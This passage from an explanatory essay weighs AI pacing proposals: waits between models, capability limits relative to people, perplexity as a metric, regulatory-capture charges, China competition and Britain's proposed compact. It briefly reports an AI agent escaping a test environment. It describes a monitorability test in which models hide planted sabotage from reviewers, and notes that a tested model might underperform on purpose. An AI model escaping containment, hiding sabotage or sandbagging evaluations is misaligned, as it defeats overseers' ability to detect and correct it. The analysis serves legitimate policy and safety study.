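A company could also take fewer but larger steps, which is a good reason to combine the wait with capability thresholds. Or it could take many small steps. If a "significantly more capable" model is one at least 20% better than the last, five successive gains of 5% would compound to almost 28% without triggering a wait. A law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had to wait, instead of the one just before it.

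The exemption for safety work would be harder to police. Research that makes a model easier to supervise may also make it better at following instructions, which customers would call an improvement in capability. Someone with access to the company's computers would have to check what the new model was doing, so the speed limit depends heavily on the embedded evaluators.

### Limits relative to people

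Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit on the same day as Amodei's essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

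Altman and Brockman have an unusual reason for wanting to limit how far AI gets ahead of people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing, "Even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI ..." I. J. Good had hoped that an ultraintelligent machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it. Altman and Brockman doubt that an explanation would be enough if nobody could follow it. Their argument is aimed at readers who think people should govern themselves and so would reject even a benevolent machine that no one understands, though someone who cares only about good outcomes might accept one.

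Altman put it slightly differently on the podcast released on 6 December, in which he also said the singularity was close. According to Stanciuc, Altman wanted common limits on "how fast and how far" self-improvement may go, so this version of his proposal covers speed as well as the gap. He called himself a natural-born accelerationist who had regretfully come to this view because he wasn't very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people.

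Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to those that didn't. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, concludes that it is a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

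That criticism is harsh, since the proposal is presented as a starting point and OpenAI has already held back at least once. In September, when an AI agent got out of a test environment, the company stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time, "at a real competitive cost". But the promise to loosen the limits as people become more capable could make the cap ineffective. Suppose the rule allows AI to be 20% more capable than people using the best approved AI. Every new model then makes its users more capable, which raises the limit for the next one. If users always catch up fully, after ten rounds the rule would allow AI about six times as capable as people were at the start.

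"Relative to people" also doesn't specify which people or which abilities. A limit based on the average adult would already forbid much ordinary software, and one based on the best mathematicians would forbid the systems that wrote the proofs of late 2026. Yet those same systems still can't match Epoch AI's staff at research. Averaging these results into one score requires deciding how far skill at proving theorems offsets poor judgment in research.

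The essay *There is no IQ for AI* argues that no single score measures how capable an AI model is. If one did, people could test a model and agree on its level, but they still disagree about whether AI is at the level of a dog, a junior programmer or a typical person. Human IQ scores work as well as they do partly because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. AI models' abilities are much less even, so a high score in one field is a poorer guide to the rest.

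### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common scale. Altman and Brockman call it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and published OpenAI's scores. He argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from one simple process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) an enormous amount of data.

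To measure a model's perplexity, researchers give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability p it assigned to each word that came next. Each word's surprisal, in bits, is −log₂ p, so a word assigned a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one assigned 25% has a surprisal of 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal.

| Next word | Model A's probability | Surprise | Model B's probability | Surprise |
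|---|---|---|---|---|
| has | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| a | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| broken | 1/16 | 4 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| leg | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Average surprise | | 2 bits | | 1.5 bits |
| Perplexity | | 4 | | about 2.8 |

Model A's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. Model B did better because it gave "broken" a higher probability. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. If the legal minimum were 3, Model A would be legal and Model B would not. Pachocki treats perplexity and cross-entropy loss as equivalent because the loss is the average surprise, usually calculated with a different base for the logarithm.

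The measure has some advantages over the computing thresholds in existing laws. Companies have learned to get much more out of each unit of computing, so a limit on the number of operations gets weaker every year, but a better model has a better score however little computing went into training it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who made this point in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for many kinds of pacing. Engineers can also track it throughout pretraining, so they could stop a run when the score reached the limit.

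But scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, because each company has its own way of dividing text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Suppose another company's model divides the same four words into eight tokens and gives the whole phrase the same probability as Model A, 1 in 256. The total surprise is still 8 bits, but the average falls from 2 bits per token to 1, and the perplexity from 4 to 2. Under the imaginary law, the second company's model would be illegal even though it predicts the phrase no better.

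Engineers can correct for this by dividing the total surprise by the number of characters. "Has a broken leg" has 16 characters with its spaces, so both models score half a bit per character. The choice of test text is a bigger problem. A model trained on hospital notes will do well on medical text and badly on chess games, and a model that has already seen the test will score better than its ability warrants. O'Shei (2026) raises the problems of tokens and data in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*. Regulators could reduce them by keeping a secret collection of new text and testing every model on it. Mowshowitz suggests comparing only models from the same family until then. That would show whether one company was speeding up, but it couldn't support a limit shared by all companies.

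Prediction is also only loosely connected to intelligence. Model B may have predicted "broken" because it inferred from earlier sentences that the patient had fallen off a ladder, or equally because it was trained on more accident reports. Its score would be the same in both cases.

OpenAI's figures suggest a more serious problem with capping perplexity. Mowshowitz reads them as showing little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The score covers only pretraining, but most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages, in which companies train models to reason at length and carry out tasks. If governments had set a cap at GPT-4's score in 2023, OpenAI could have made nearly all of its improvements up to late 2025 without exceeding the limit. The figures may contain some error, since OpenAI changed how it divided text into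 tokens during this period, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, and thinks that pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

Perplexity also doesn't measure danger. Two companies could start from the same pretrained model, and one could add careful safeguards while the other gave its version a bank account and administrator passwords. Perplexity can't be used to predict what an agent will do, in O'Shei's words, "when handed an API key", a credential that lets a program use other services. He would rather base limits on tests, run in isolated environments, of whether models complete tasks, respect access restrictions and behave safely.

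Perplexity is least useful for comparing AI with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people predict the next token in a text and found them consistently worse at it than even small language models of the time. By this measure, AI surpassed people before ChatGPT existed, and long before it could do a week's work or prove a famous conjecture. Perplexity could be used to define levels of capability, but deciding which level is too high requires some other basis.

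Altman and Brockman partly accept this, because they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a better basis for a limit, and evaluators could test it by instructing a model to hide sabotage in some of its work, then counting how often reviewers found it. If reviewers with their usual tools caught 95 of 100 planted flaws from one model but only 60 from its successor, the successor would be too hard to monitor for safe use, whatever its perplexity. The limit would loosen only when supervision improved. However, a model that knows it is being tested might hide its sabotage less skilfully than it could, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

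### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's plan met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). The most common complaint is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. Axios reported that David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, used the term about the November plan. In September, he had already described the alarm about AI as a political ploy and suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

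Sacks's most specific argument is that one proposed rule would burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals, because it would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his calculation that this is about a hundredth of what the leading models use. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If audits cost every covered company $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than a thousandth of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half.

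This is a strong objection to a low threshold, but it hardly applies to the wait. Small developers whose models don't advance the frontier would never have to wait, while the leader would have to leave its best model idle as competitors could use theirs to catch up. A company writing rules for its own benefit would probably choose different ones, and it would also want protection from lawsuits and stricter state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes both protections. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he thinks companies that comply with it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

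Anthropic could still benefit in less obvious ways. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* observes that it is "pretty convenient if your competition pauses development" while billions of dollars in revenue keep coming in. A cap on capability would spare the leading companies the cost of the next large training run, though it would also let others reach the same level. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delays. Investors don't seem to have expected the delays to hurt the company much, but one morning's share price doesn't show whether they were considering regulation.

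Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the head of the leading company, which was then about to sell shares to the public, decide how fast the whole industry advances. He worries that the industry will be allowed to regulate itself, so a rule with independent testers and public enforcement would answer much of his objection. It would not answer Sacks's objection, because Sacks fears that Washington will adopt Amodei's rules.

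Sacks also asks why companies need the government's permission to slow down, and *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents this argument as decisive. Anthropic delayed its training run without any law requiring it to, which supports him up to a point. But Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days and has adopted a wait of 14 days for his own company. If he means what he recommends, the most likely reason for the difference is one that Sacks leaves out, which is that a company that waits alone falls behind. Altman and Brockman likewise want shared rules so that cautious companies aren't left behind. Competitors who privately agree to hold back their products may also violate antitrust law, so companies might need permission to slow down together, even though a single company doesn't need it.

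### Rivals abroad

A law that binds every American company would still leave foreign ones free to continue. For this reason, Amodei rejects a general pause as both infeasible and undesirable. He writes, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Parekh reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

That lead limits how long American companies can wait. If the lead is six months, Chinese companies don't wait, and each day of waiting sets an American company back a full day, then two waits of 90 days would use up the whole lead, as would three of 60 days or thirteen of 14. The actual loss should be smaller, because work with older models continues. It would be smaller still if Chinese developers make some of their progress by learning from American models, since slower leaders would give them less to learn from. But if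 models are close to speeding up their own development, a company that waits could lose much more than the days it spent waiting.

Amodei replies that the United States can slow China down by other means, mainly tighter controls on advanced chips, and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. The reply is fairly persuasive for a two-week wait but less so for a 90-day wait at every generation, which would need either very effective chip controls or Chinese cooperation. There has been a little cooperation. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline doesn't slow AI development in either country.

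An agreement to slow AI development would be harder to verify than the missile treaties Anthropic mentioned in June. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned a whole class of missiles, which inspectors could count and watch being destroyed. It still collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of violating it. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but it is hard to tell from outside whether its chips are serving customers or training a successor model. External evaluators could determine this if governments let them inside.

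Britain hopes to start with something less ambitious. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree when Britain leads it in 2027. He had already floated the idea of a global deal in September, when he presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists four guardrails:

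- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham saw the need for action as urgent because of recursive self-improvement, which he called a "dangerous tipping point". But none of the four guardrails restricts how fast AI may improve or how capable it may become. A company could meet the second and third while building successors to its models as quickly as it liked. The first comes closest to a limit, because a government that took it literally would have to stop any model whose developers couldn't show they were able to intervene.

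Britain's own AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will keep working as AI becomes more powerful, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. If the standards include a test that a model can fail, the first guardrail could limit AI development in practice.
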